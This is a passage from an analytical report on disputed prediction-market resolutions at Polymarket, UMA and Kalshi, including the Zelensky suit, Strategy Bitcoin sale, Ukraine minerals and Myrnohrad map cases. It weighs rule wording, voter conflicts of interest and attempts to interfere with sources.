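In each of the June disputes, "too early" meant that voters thought Zelensky had not worn a suit. They could not yet declare No because he still had time to wear one. The proposal behind the 30 June dispute came at 11:51 p.m. New York time, about eight minutes before the market's deadline. Polymarket Guide's *The Final Vote* explains that this made another round necessary, because UMA's voters judge a proposal by the moment of its submission.

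The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that the market had "originally resolved" Yes on 1 July and that UMA then flipped it. That Yes was probably the same proposal, since 11:51 p.m. in New York was already 1 July in universal time. The only final verdict was No, on 8 July.

The Defiant put the total trading volume at $242 million, while Struct's page shows $275 million and 8,800 traders. More than 57% of the $242 million, or about $138 million, changed hands in the last six days, after the deadline. By then the pictures were public and Zelensky could no longer affect the outcome, so traders were betting on what the token holders would decide.

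Traders predicted the vote well. Yes never rose above 20 cents during the final stage, even though many people on social media thought the answer was obviously Yes. UMA's voters had already ruled on nearly the same clothes, which made them much easier to predict than Metaculus' administrators had been on the question about Russian troops in Kyiv.

UMA.rocks, a large group that votes on behalf of other token holders, announced on 6 July that it would vote for the even split. Other voters mocked the decision, and the price of Yes rose from about 1 cent to 4. The next day UMA.rocks switched to No, citing the risk of losing stake to the penalty, according to Polymarket Guide. It may also have changed its mind about the jacket, but it did not give that as a reason.

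The ballot was also less secret than its design suggests. Voters could discuss how they planned to vote, as UMA.rocks did, and could watch others reveal their answers during the second 24 hours. Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction* describes a holder who committed votes from three wallets of around 2 million tokens each and revealed only one. Some people suspected that the wallets held different answers, which would have let the holder see which answer was winning before choosing a vote to reveal. Nobody has shown that they did, and the penalty for the two missed votes would have been the same as for two wrong ones.

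### The case for Yes and the case for No

The best argument for Yes came from Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, who said the criteria depended on what the media believed, not on what voters thought of the outfit. Even if Zelensky's clothes were no different at the NATO summit in June than in Berlin in May, the coverage was. Only a handful of articles had mentioned the clothes in May, while many called them a suit in June. Voters could therefore have consistently answered No to the first market and Yes to the second.

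Supporters of No replied that the reports were too mixed to show a consensus, and that the burden of proof was on Yes. They said that Zelensky wore no tie and that his jacket looked more stylised than an ordinary suit jacket. Some articles also called it a "suit jacket" or a blazer. When a Yes supporter pointed out that *The New York Times* had used both "suit" and "suit jacket" for the same outfit, critics answered that different reporters had written the articles.

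Precedent was the other main argument for No. If UMA had decided in May that the Berlin outfit was not a suit, traders could reasonably rely on that decision a month later. Following precedent makes rulings predictable, which is valuable to people with money at stake, but anyone who thought the May ruling was wrong would see the July one as the same error.

The No side also distrusted its opponents' motives. Polymarket Guide's *Accusations from the "No" Side* describes one trader who spent over $330,000 on cheap Yes shares that would have paid $13.4 million, then sold them on 5 July at a loss of about $263,000. Others pointed to the more than 24,000 comments and to the proposal just before midnight. These points might explain why so many people argued for Yes, but they are not evidence of what Zelensky wore.

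Polymarket's clarification pointed towards No, in line with the earlier market. A clarification is not allowed to change a question's fundamental intent, and voters are supposed to consider it. Some Yes supporters thought it was wrong, and one argued that Polymarket had no authority over the criteria once the market was open. Who was right hardly matters to a voter who wants to be with the majority. Everybody had read the clarification and knew that the others had too, which made it an excellent Schelling point. Clarifications usually come before anyone proposes an outcome. In 83% of the cases Nechepurenko could match to an oracle request, the clarification arrived after the request and before the first proposal. In the Berlin dispute, Polymarket issued one only after someone had challenged a Yes proposal.

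The most serious accusation was that large token holders had bet on No and then voted for it. A few holders do control much of the vote, and UMA does not stop voters from trading in the markets they decide. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders want their tokens to gain value, and that manipulating the oracle would make them worthless. He later called the accusations "meritless". The Defiant also found no proof of manipulation.

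Lambur's argument is convincing for obvious lies. If UMA declared that the wrong team had won the Super Bowl, everybody would know, and the token's price would probably collapse. A doubtful ruling on whether a jacket counts as a suit is far less damaging, because many observers will think it correct and the rest cannot prove otherwise. The threat to the token's price is therefore weakest on vague questions, where a voter with a bet would also find it easiest to justify the profitable answer. This weakness in the deterrent does not show that anyone exploited it. If voters wanted to follow precedent and feared the penalty, that is enough to explain a 93% vote.

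### Whether "suit" had a fact to find

People had all the relevant evidence but disagreed about whether Zelensky's outfit counted as a suit. The photographs were sharp, nobody disputed the date, and a closer look at the fabric would not have changed many minds. "Suit" is a vague predicate, meaning that some outfits clearly qualify, some clearly don't, and others are borderline. A matching jacket and trousers with a shirt and tie is a suit, a fleece with combat trousers isn't, and Zelensky's outfit fell in between. The menswear expert whom *Wired* consulted, quoted in The Defiant, also considered it borderline, saying that it met the technical definition but "most people would not think of that as a suit."

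If the question was simply whether Zelensky wore a suit, there may have been no event truth to find, because English usage does not define "suit" precisely enough. The market's rules, however, relied on press reports, which can be counted. If most of the outlets that described the clothes called them a suit, as DL News found, the criteria favoured Yes. But "consensus" is also vague. It is unclear whether six outlets out of ten would be enough, or whether a reporter who writes "suit" in passing has confirmed that he wore one.

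UMA's voters also consider what they call the spirit of the market, meaning how a reasonable participant would have understood it at the start. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* illustrates this with a market on whether somebody ate a sandwich. Most people would assume that a hot dog didn't count, although some definitions include it. By this standard, No was a sensible answer, because traders in April 2025 were wondering whether Zelensky would go back to the kind of suit he had worn before the invasion. According to the guide, however, the voters are not consistent. They refused to rely on press reports for the winner of a motor race in Detroit but accepted them for New York's Democratic mayoral primary, though the rules of both markets allowed such reports.

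The verdict of No is therefore defensible given what traders had in mind but doubtful under the written criteria, and the label, which is just No, does not show this.

The even split would have reflected the doubt, but it was not neutral, because it would have paid 50 cents for every share, whatever its holder had paid. The trader with $330,000 in Yes shares would have received about $6.7 million, roughly twenty times the stake, and people who had bought No at 97 cents would have lost nearly half their money. Lambur had opposed a split during the Berlin dispute because he thought the market required a clear answer. Some people suggested refunds, but after about $250 million of trading it was not obvious who should get what back.

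One sentence in the rules about ties and matching fabric could have settled the matter, but it is harder to predict which word will need such a sentence. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 549 Polymarket events that later led to disputes and 549 that did not. The best model told them apart 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the wording is not decisive in whether a dispute occurs.

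This claim seems too strong. Many disputes are about premature proposals, which would hide the effect of vague wording in such a test. Vagueness is also hard to see until a borderline case comes up. The word "suit" would have caused no trouble if Zelensky had worn a fleece, or a pinstripe suit with a tie, to The Hague.

### A "permanent" peace

A year later, a similar dispute arose over an even larger market. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that Iran had closed. Polymarket had a market on whether the two countries would reach a permanent peace deal, and traders disagreed over whether the interim agreement counted. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on 15 June, before any final verdict, that the decision was now up to UMA's token holders,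 nine of whom controlled half the voting power.

"Permanent" is difficult in a different way from "suit" because, taken literally, it is a claim about the future. Two governments may sincerely describe a peace as permanent and be fighting again six weeks later, and an interim arrangement may last for fifty years. Since voters can't know by the market's deadline how long a peace will last, they can only check the text of the agreement and how the two governments describe it. In practice, the question becomes whether the governments have declared a permanent end to hostilities.

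On that reading, the word "interim" counts heavily against Yes. A supporter of Yes would have to argue that the agreement ended the fighting for good and left only other matters for later. Whether that argument holds depends on the agreement's exact terms and on how much of a peace must be in place before it counts as a deal. Struct showed No at 88% in one snapshot of the market with a 15 June deadline. That price could reflect doubts about peace, doubts about how token holders would read "permanent", or both.

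## Strategy's Bitcoin sale: the event happened and the market paid No

The word "sells" is much clearer than "suit" or "permanent". In spring 2026, Polymarket ran a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any Bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 Bitcoin in the last week of May and disclosed the sale to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, but the market paid No.

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, began as a data software company. According to Fortune (2026), Michael Saylor, its executive chairman, started buying Bitcoin for it in 2020 and built the business around accumulating more. Its last disclosed Bitcoin sale was in December 2022. Polymarket offered a question on whether Strategy would sell Bitcoin, with a series of deadlines, and the answer was always No until June 2026.

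### The rules and the sale

Cross quotes the market's rules in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The market would pay Yes if the company sold "any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. New York time on the date in the market's title, and No otherwise. The primary source was "information from MSTR and on-chain data", meaning the company, whose stock symbol is MSTR, and the public record of Bitcoin transactions. A consensus of credible reporting could also count. The rules set no deadline for disclosing a sale.

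The main events were as follows, in New York time:

- 5 May: Strategy's executives said they would consider selling Bitcoin, as Bloomberg's *Strategy’s Saylor Signals Potential Shift to Bitcoin Sales* (2026) reported.
- 26 May: Strategy (2026) announced that it had held about 843,738 Bitcoin the day before.
- Late May: People who track Bitcoin wallets noticed Strategy moving coins to Coinbase Prime, a service for large investors, according to BeInCrypto's *MicroStrategy Sells Bitcoin For the First Time Since 2022* (2026).
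- 26 to 31 May: Strategy sold 32 Bitcoin for about $2.5 million.
- 31 May, 11:59 p.m.: The market's deadline passed.
- 1 June, morning: Strategy disclosed the sale. The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) appeared at 8:09 a.m., and the price of Yes rose from about 10 cents to 80.
- 1 June, 1:00 p.m.: Polymarket posted a clarification. Yes fell below 1 cent within seconds, according to Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that covered the dispute for its clients.
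- 1 to 4 June: Traders disputed two proposals of No, which sent the market to a vote of UMA's token holders. The final verdict was No.

In July, Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reported that two investors had sued Polymarket over the verdict.

The best evidence for the date of the sale is Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form on which US public companies disclose important events. It gives the period of the sale as 26 to 31 May, with figures as of 4:00 p.m. on the last day, so the sale was complete almost eight hours before the deadline. Strategy had 843,706 Bitcoin left, 32 fewer than in its previous filing. The amount sold was only about 0.004% of the company's holdings, but a sale of "any" Bitcoin counted under the rules. Both sides of the dispute agreed that the sale had happened in May.

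Reports of the trading volume vary widely. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) put it at more than $60 million, Cross at $175.2 million and Galaxy at $301 million. CryptoSlate's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* gives $400 million, which seems to cover all the deadlines together. Some of the difference may come from when each outlet checked. A snapshot on Struct, apparently taken shortly before Strategy's disclosure, shows only $7.56 million. Even by the lowest of the later figures, most of the trading came after the snapshot, when the sale was already complete and traders were arguing over it.

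### Date of sale or date of disclosure

Polymarket wrote in its clarification that none of the named sources had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe. It added, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Under this reading, Strategy had to sell Bitcoin by 31 May, and the public also had to be able to confirm it by then.

The argument for Yes was that the outcome depended only on when Strategy sold. The list of sources determined which evidence counted, and the filing was plainly information from the company. One trader, 0xDinosaur, wrote that "A sale date and a disclosure date are not the same thing." BeInCrypto at first read the market the same way, and its headline said the sale had given a trader a $200,000 win.

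Polymarket also had wording for markets that depend on when a transaction is announced. The rules of another market, on whether Strategy would announce a purchase of more than 1,000 Bitcoin in early June, counted announcements made in the period "regardless of when the actual purchases were made". The sale market's rules had no such sentence, so a trader who compared the two texts could reasonably conclude that the date of the sale counted.

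Supporters of No answered that no sale had been confirmed by the deadline. A market also has to end at some point. If later evidence can always change the answer, nobody can safely declare No on 1 June, because the company might reveal a May sale in August. This is a good reason to put an evidence cutoff in the rules, but a weaker reason to add one afterwards, especially when the company disclosed the sale the next morning. A rule that allowed a week for confirmation would have let the market end promptly and still count the sale.

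Polymarket's reading also shortened the period the market effectively covered. Strategy reported its Bitcoin holdings about once a week, and its 26 May filing covered the period up to 25 May. A sale after that would normally become public in June, too late to count unless somebody could prove it from the blockchain.

The transfers to Coinbase Prime were visible before the deadline, but they did not prove a sale, because a company can move coins to such a service and keep them. One trader, willo2, estimated that Strategy had deposited about $30 million in Bitcoin. That is roughly twelve times what it turned out to have sold.

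Polymarket's past verdicts do not show which reading was normal. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) dated 208 geopolitical events by the first public report that met each market's rules, and these dates reproduced Polymarket's verdicts in 98% of the markets concerned. This does not establish that Polymarket usually goes by the date of disclosure, because reports of a missile strike tend to appear within hours, and the date of the strike itself would probably give the same verdict in nearly every case. The two readings give different verdicts mainly for events that stay private for a while, such as a company's trades.

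Disclosure can also make the date of an event unclear. Five weeks after the filing, Fortune mistakenly wrote that Strategy had sold the 32 Bitcoin in June.

Galaxy called the clarification a retroactive rule change. It disclosed that it held Yes shares, so it stood to gain from that view, but its account of the sale matches the filing. Galaxy wants Polymarket to label each market as event-based or confirmation-based when it opens, and not to change the label once people have bet. Either label would have prevented this dispute.

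Some traders suspected deliberate unfairness, not just bad drafting. Willo2, who had bought heavily after rereading the rules and the filing, said he had lost $500,000. He accused Polymarket of waiting for the filing so that experienced traders could sell Yes shares to newcomers before the rules changed. He also argued, according to The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), that if the rules had really required disclosure by 31 May, the market would have closed that night. That argument is weak, because Polymarket often lets trading continue until a market resolves, as it did for a week after the suit market's deadline. The order of events is consistent with his suspicion, but also with Polymarket noticing a gap in its rules only when the filing exposed it.

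### Why the later versions could pay Yes

The versions of the market with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December 2026 both resolved Yes without a dispute. These outcomes can seem to contradict the No resolution, since all the versions had the same wording and concerned the same 32 Bitcoin.

Fan and colleagues call such a series a deadline ladder. An event that happens by an early deadline has also happened by every later one, so the later contracts must pay whenever an earlier one does. The reverse does not hold. Both readings of the rules respect this order:

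| Deadline | If the sale date counts | If public confirmation counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | No | No | No |
| 31 May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| 30 June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two readings give different answers only for the May version, and the verdicts all match the column for public confirmation. The verdicts would have been inconsistent if May had resolved Yes and June had resolved No. The later verdicts show that the resolver accepted the filing as proof of a sale, so the objection to the May verdict has to be about how its rules were worded and when Polymarket explained them.

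### Changing the rules after people have bet

Polymarket publishes clarifications on the blockchain through a "bulletin board", as additional context that does not replace the original rules. It issues them only in rare and unforeseen circumstances, and traders can ask for one on its public chat server.

Clarifications can be useful. Polymarket Guide's *Timing* describes some that came before an event, so traders knew how Polymarket would treat it. Others came afterwards. When the United States added Russian procurement entities to a sanctions list, traders disagreed over whether this counted as new sanctions, and Polymarket clarified that it did. Such a clarification comes very close to announcing the verdict. UMA's *What are Prediction Market Clarifications?* (2025) reports that Polymarket went further in a market on whether the United States would ban TikTok in 2025, writing that the market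 should resolve Yes.

Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications from market creators in records up to the end of November 2025. They covered 1,350 questions, fewer than 1% of the 185,550 in the data. Nechepurenko then matched the clarifications to requests, the formal calls for an answer that Polymarket's software sends to UMA's oracle. There were 1,711 matches, because a dispute can create a second request for the same question. In 1,426 of them, or 83%, the clarification came between the request and the first proposed answer. It came before the request in only 58 matches, and after the oracle had settled the request in 51.

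The 83% can include clarifications posted before the outcome was known, because the software normally creates the request when it sets up the market. The interval up to the first proposal can therefore include all the trading before the event as well as the hours after it. A note posted a week before an election is counted with one posted once the votes are in. Nechepurenko could not separate them because the records do not show when the outside event happened or became known, so the figure does not establish that Polymarket usually waits for the outcome before it explains its rules. The records do show that most clarifications reach markets in which people may already hold bets.

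The Strategy market is too recent to be in these data, but it followed the same sequence. Polymarket's note appeared after the request and before the first proposal of No. A reader could not tell from the sequence alone that the note also came after the deadline, the filing and a large amount of betting.

Clarifications are formally advice, so UMA voters could enforce the ban on changing a question's fundamental intent by voting against any clarification that broke it. But UMA wrote in March 2025 that its token vote "has never voted against a clarification", and Galaxy reported that this was still true in June 2026. Every clarification may have been right. However, voters gain by siding with the majority, and the record gives them reason to expect the majority to follow the clarification, so in practice the clarification decides the vote.

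This makes the voters' own bets less important here than in the suit market. The Defiant cited a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found about one in five disputes had a voter with money on the outcome. Such a voter may well have backed No in June 2026, but a voter with nothing at stake would almost certainly have done the same.

### What an informed forecaster should have predicted

Suppose a forecaster knew on 30 May that Strategy had sold some Bitcoin. The answer to the question in the title was then certainly Yes, but the forecaster should have given a Yes verdict a probability below 100%. That probability depended on *c*, the chance that the public could confirm the sale by the deadline, and *s*, the chance that the resolver would go by the date of the sale if the public could not confirm it in time. If timely confirmation guarantees a Yes, the probability of a Yes verdict is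 *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*. With *c* at 10%, because the next filing was due in June, and *s* at 50%, the forecast should be 55%.

By the morning of 1 June, this forecaster's information was public and it was too late for a timely confirmation, so the forecast was now simply *s*. Traders priced Yes at about 80 cents, which implies they saw roughly a one-in-five chance that Yes would lose even though the event had demonstrably happened. The plain wording favoured Yes, but the need for the market to have a definite end favoured No.

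The right forecast for Yes dropped to almost zero at 1:00 p.m., when Polymarket published its interpretation of the question, because UMA's voters had never rejected one of Polymarket's interpretations. Nobody had learned anything new about Strategy's Bitcoin. On the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), a forecaster who stayed at 99% Yes because the sale was real would have scored 0.98, while one who moved to 1% would have scored 0.0001.

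The second forecaster only needed to know that the voters would follow the clarification. They could still have believed that Strategy had sold Bitcoin and that Polymarket had misread its own rules. Anyone who later treats the verdict as the answer to the question in the market's title will record that Strategy sold no Bitcoin by 31 May 2026, and will count the forecaster who based their forecast on the facts as badly wrong.

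## The Ukraine minerals market and the Myrnohrad map: suspected interference with the outcome

In the Strategy market, both sides agreed on what had happened and argued over the rules. People with money at stake can also try to change the verdict. UMA's token holders can vote on markets they have bet on, and someone who cannot sway the vote may try to change the resolver's source, such as a map or a news report. Polymarket traders have complained of both.

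### A minerals deal that nobody had signed

In early 2025 the United States and Ukraine were negotiating over Ukraine's minerals, which President Trump saw as a way for Ukraine to repay American aid. Polymarket asked whether they would agree to a deal by 31 March. The market resolved to Yes on 25 March, although neither government had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Struct lists 10,221 traders and a volume of $9 million, compared with the $7 million in CryptoSlate's headline.

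At the time of the vote, the market had six days left and could not yet resolve No, so voters who thought there was no deal should have answered "too early". The Yes verdict closed the market, so the last week of negotiations could not affect the payout.

Suspicion fell on one large token holder. Wu Blockchain, a crypto news outlet, reported that this holder had used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* gives the same share but attributes it to a single wallet. The blockchain shows how many tokens each wallet voted with but not who owns it, so the claim that one person controlled all three is an inference. CryptoSlate does not report that the holder had bet on Yes.

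A quarter of the votes could not have decided the outcome alone. Under UMA's rules an answer needs 65% of all staked tokens, so wallets with at least another 40% of the votes must have backed Yes. Some of them may have belonged to the same person. The owners of others may have thought Yes was right, or expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty for losing. Blocking an answer is easier, since it takes only a little over 35%, so a holder with 25% needs just over 10% from other voters.

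Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* calls the vote an attack, which assumes that Yes was plainly wrong. The rules leave some room for doubt. They required the two countries to "agree to any deal" that explicitly involved Ukrainian rare earth elements, and an announcement was enough, even if the deal was never signed or never took effect. According to Fidelity's *Trump says US will sign Ukraine minerals deal soon*, the two governments had said earlier in March that they had agreed to conclude a comprehensive agreement on Ukraine's critical minerals as soon as possible. A voter could take that statement for the announcement of a deal.

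That reading is strained. Governments that agree to conclude a deal soon have not yet made one, and Trump was still promising a signature a few days before the verdict. The rules also required a deal to cover "rare earth elements" explicitly, and "critical minerals" is a broader term. Yes therefore looks wrong about both the event and the criteria, although a voter could have chosen it in good faith.

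Polymarket's next market on the subject had tighter wording. According to Struct, it required the two countries to "enact or sign" a deal by the end of April, defined "enacted" as signed or formally adopted by both, and covered minerals in general. The March announcement would not have met these terms.

Polymarket conceded that the March market had "resolved against the expectations of our users". It called the event "unprecedented" and promised better monitoring, but it refused refunds because the market had resolved according to protocol. UMA took the same position. Yellow connects the case to UMA's later restriction on who may propose outcomes, but the main allegation concerned voting, and any token holder can still vote.

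The case also drew attention to how much it would cost to capture the oracle. The pseudonymous founder of DefiLlama, a crypto data site, calculated that 51% of all UMA tokens were worth $63 million, while Polymarket held $120 million. By that comparison, an attacker could buy control of the verdicts for about half the money that depended on them. The real cost is hard to estimate. An attacker would need only a share of the staked tokens, which makes the attack cheaper, but buying that many would drive up their price, and by Lambur's argument the attacker's tokens would lose their value. The $120 million was also spread over many markets.

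### Voters with bets

Garrick Wilhelm, from British Columbia, bet $567 in spring 2026 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed over whether that counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Wilhelm learned that anonymous token holders would decide the dispute. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* investigation of these voters, includes his story.

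The *Journal*'s investigation linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). The investigation also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a bet on the outcome.

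These figures show that conflicts of interest are common, but they don't measure how often those conflicts change a verdict. A voter with a Polymarket account may have no bet in the disputed market. A dispute counts towards the one in five even if the only voter with a bet had few tokens and was on the losing side. But the true share could be higher, because the count misses anyone who votes from one wallet and bets from another with no visible link between them.

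At least one voter, known as Scout, has acknowledged regularly voting on markets in which he had positions. UMA.rocks, the group that had wavered over the suit vote, removed Scout, a prominent member, over allegations of market manipulation. He told the *Journal* that the alternative to such voters was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, because the people who follow a market closely enough to judge a difficult case are often those who have bet on it. This is a reason to hear from traders, but not to let them vote, since they could present their evidence to somebody with nothing at stake.

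A voter with a large share of the vote can also move a price just by announcing how they will vote. On the evening of 29 March 2026, the odds in a market on whether Trump had spoken with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, began to climb and reached 96.5%. Barron's (2026) found no fresh news of a conversation. A message on Discord, a chat service, seemed to have moved the price. In it, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had declared for Yes. Two UMA voters had positions in the same market.

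Bloomberg's analysis covered a longer period, three years, and found that nine wallets accounted for about half of all the tokens voted on Polymarket disputes. According to the passage that Cross quotes, they "essentially always voted together and for the winning position." That they won adds little to the finding that they voted together. If nine wallets have half of the staked tokens and always agree, the remaining holders have at most 50%, which is short of the required 65%, so no answer can win against the nine. They will be on the winning side of every vote that produces a winner, whether they are honest or not.

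Their agreement with one another is harder to interpret. The wallets could have a common owner, or owners who coordinate. But honest voters would also agree on the many easy disputes, such as those over proposals made before the event was due. Each owner may also be following the expected majority, as the penalty encourages. Telling these explanations apart would require checking how the nine voted in close cases where they had bet on different outcomes.

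DL News had a similar difficulty with a Discord channel for traders called Poly Alpha. It could not verify the accusations against the channel's members, but it found that wallets belonging to prominent members had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost money in them. One member, Kylasa, was among the top ten winners in seven such markets. Kylasa denied any wrongdoing and said that members regularly disagreed about outcomes. People who rig votes would be expected to win often in disputed markets, but so would people who are good at predicting the votes.

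Polymarket describes UMA's token holders on its website as "an impartial arbiter", but in its terms of use it disclaims responsibility for disputes over how its contracts resolve. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. Polymarket and Risk Labs confirmed in 2025 that they planned to improve or replace the process, but Cross, again citing Bloomberg, reported that the plans were on hold.

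Outlook Money, also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

### A false advance on the map

A source can mislead even a voter who has no bets and no fear of a penalty. In November 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture a particular intersection in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. Like Metaculus' question about Chasiv Yar, it relied on the online map of the Institute for the Study of War. According to Struct, the intersection counted as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map by 11:59 p.m. New York time, and the answer would still be Yes if Russia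 later lost it.

Because of that last rule, mistakes on the map favored Yes. A false advance had to appear only once for the market to pay Yes. If the map missed a real advance, the market would still pay Yes as long as the institute added it before the deadline.

404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad as the market was resolving, and that the advance was later removed. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* found no sign that Russian forces had advanced there, and Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) confirms that the market still paid Yes.

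The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on 17 November, describes the edit made on the night of 15 to 16 November as "unauthorized and unapproved". Staff removed it before the next day's work began, and it never formed part of the institute's assessment of the front. The institute apologised to its readers but did not mention Polymarket. It separately told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps to settle bets.

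Who made the edit, and why, is much less certain. On 18 November the institute removed one of its researchers' names from its website and from the credits of its daily maps. One unnamed source indicated to Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. The institute did not answer the magazine's questions, and the article presents no evidence that he had placed a bet or that a trader had paid him. Interference is likely, because the false advance appeared on the night the bets fell due and covered the intersection that people were betting on. But this doesn't identify the person responsible or show who profited.

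Traders also pointed to an earlier case in Kupiansk, another Ukrainian city. On 29 October, shortly before a market resolved, the institute's map showed Russia in control of a railway there, while two rival maps did not. This is weaker evidence, because maps of a moving front often differ and the institute disowned only the mid-November edit in its statement.

The published times also conflict. According to 404 Media, the map showed the capture just before 10:48 universal time on 15 November, which was 5:48 a.m. in New York. The institute dated the edit to the following night. The difference could affect the verdict, because an edit made after midnight in New York would have come too late to count, even for a resolver who accepted the map as shown.

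Responsible Statecraft reported that users had put $1.3 million into the market and that a handful had made profits of up to 33,000%. To earn that return, a trader would have had to buy Yes at about 0.3 cents. Struct shows a volume of $289,000, from 576 traders, for the contract that ended on 15 November. The larger figure may include contracts with other deadlines. Neither figure measures what the winners received, because trading volume counts a share again each time it changes hands.

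Yes traded at 0.3 cents, which implies a probability of about 0.3%. A forecaster who gave the same probability would have been right about Myrnohrad but received a Brier score of 0.99, almost the worst possible.

A careful, honest resolver who opened the map a minute before the deadline, while it showed the false advance, would have reported Yes, because the intersection was red and that was the criterion in the rules. The label would have been false even though the resolver neither lied nor misread the map, because the error was already in the source. Barring people with bets from voting would not have prevented this, nor would giving the decision to a court that looked only at the map.

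The rules contained one safeguard, a note that "temporary glitches or errors in the map" would not be considered. An unapproved edit that disappeared by morning seems to be such an error, so the criteria, read in full, pointed to No. But a resolver could apply the note only after recognising the red shading as an error. Checking DeepStateMap might have raised doubts, but the rules mentioned it only as a replacement if the institute's map became unavailable. The institute disowned the edit on 17 November, after the winners had been paid. A two-day delay would probably have prevented that payout.

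The institute has since started adding a note to its map while staff are editing it, and another when the day's version is final. A market's rules could therefore specify that only the final version counts. This would exclude a stray overnight edit, but not a mistake that the institute had approved.

Interference with the event itself can leave the label correct. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) concerns contracts that depend on the price of Bitcoin. If a trader buys enough Bitcoin to push the price above a threshold just before such a contract settles, the trader has cheated the other side, but the price was still above the threshold, so a label of Yes is correct.

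### Threats against a reporter

Many markets rely on news reports, and traders can contact the reporters who write them. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh, about 500 metres from homes. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, with $17 million at stake according to Parameter (2026). Intercepted missiles did not qualify for a Yes, so traders who had bet on No needed this missile to have been intercepted, contrary to Fabian's report.

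Fabian (2026) describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*. According to Gambling Update's *Polymarket bettors tried to make a reporter change his story* (2026), it began with e-mails in Hebrew that pressed him to revise the report. Attempted bribes and death threats came later. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) quotes a WhatsApp message telling him that he had "90 minutes left to update the lie". Common Dreams (2026) quotes another, whose sender blamed him for a loss of $900,000 and promised to spend at least as much to "finish" him.

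NDTV wrote that Fabian briefly considered changing the report but decided to stand by it. Polymarket condemned the harassment, said it had banned the accounts "for all involved", and promised to pass their details to the authorities.

The evidence of attempted interference is stronger in Fabian's case than in the minerals or Myrnohrad markets. *The Washington Post* reviewed one of the messages, and Polymarket accepted in its response that its users took part. The attempt failed, so it did not corrupt the source. If Fabian had given in, a resolver would have found a respected correspondent's statement that the missile had been intercepted. The resolver could hardly have distinguished it from an honest correction, since first reports in wartime often need correcting. A reporter who changes a story under threat also has good reason to keep quiet about it, so it is hard to know whether such threats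 have ever worked.

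## Kalshi: the exchange settles its own markets

Kalshi, Polymarket's larger American rival, decides its own disputed outcomes, whereas Polymarket leaves them to token holders, some of whom have bets. An analyst estimated that Kalshi handled $20.1 billion of trading in November 2026, about 65% of the industry's total (Sieroty, *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, 2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, supervises Kalshi. As on Polymarket, a contract normally pays $1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, but Kalshi can instead split the dollar between the two sides.

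### From filed terms to payout

Kalshi writes contract terms as templates and files them with the CFTC. In 2022, it amended a template for contracts on whether a storm would reach at least a certain hurricane category. The storm, category and date were left blank for Kalshi to fill in whenever a new storm got a name. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that exchanges can create contracts this way without the regulator's explicit approval. A template saves work, but its author may not have anticipated the particular storm or politician it is later used for.

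Kalshi's staff check the outcome against sources named in advance, such as official statistics or league results, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a study of AI resolvers. A contract's terms may also specify which version of a result counts. In one Kalshi sports contract, a league's decision to strip a team of a title changes the outcome only if it comes before the contract's expiration date.

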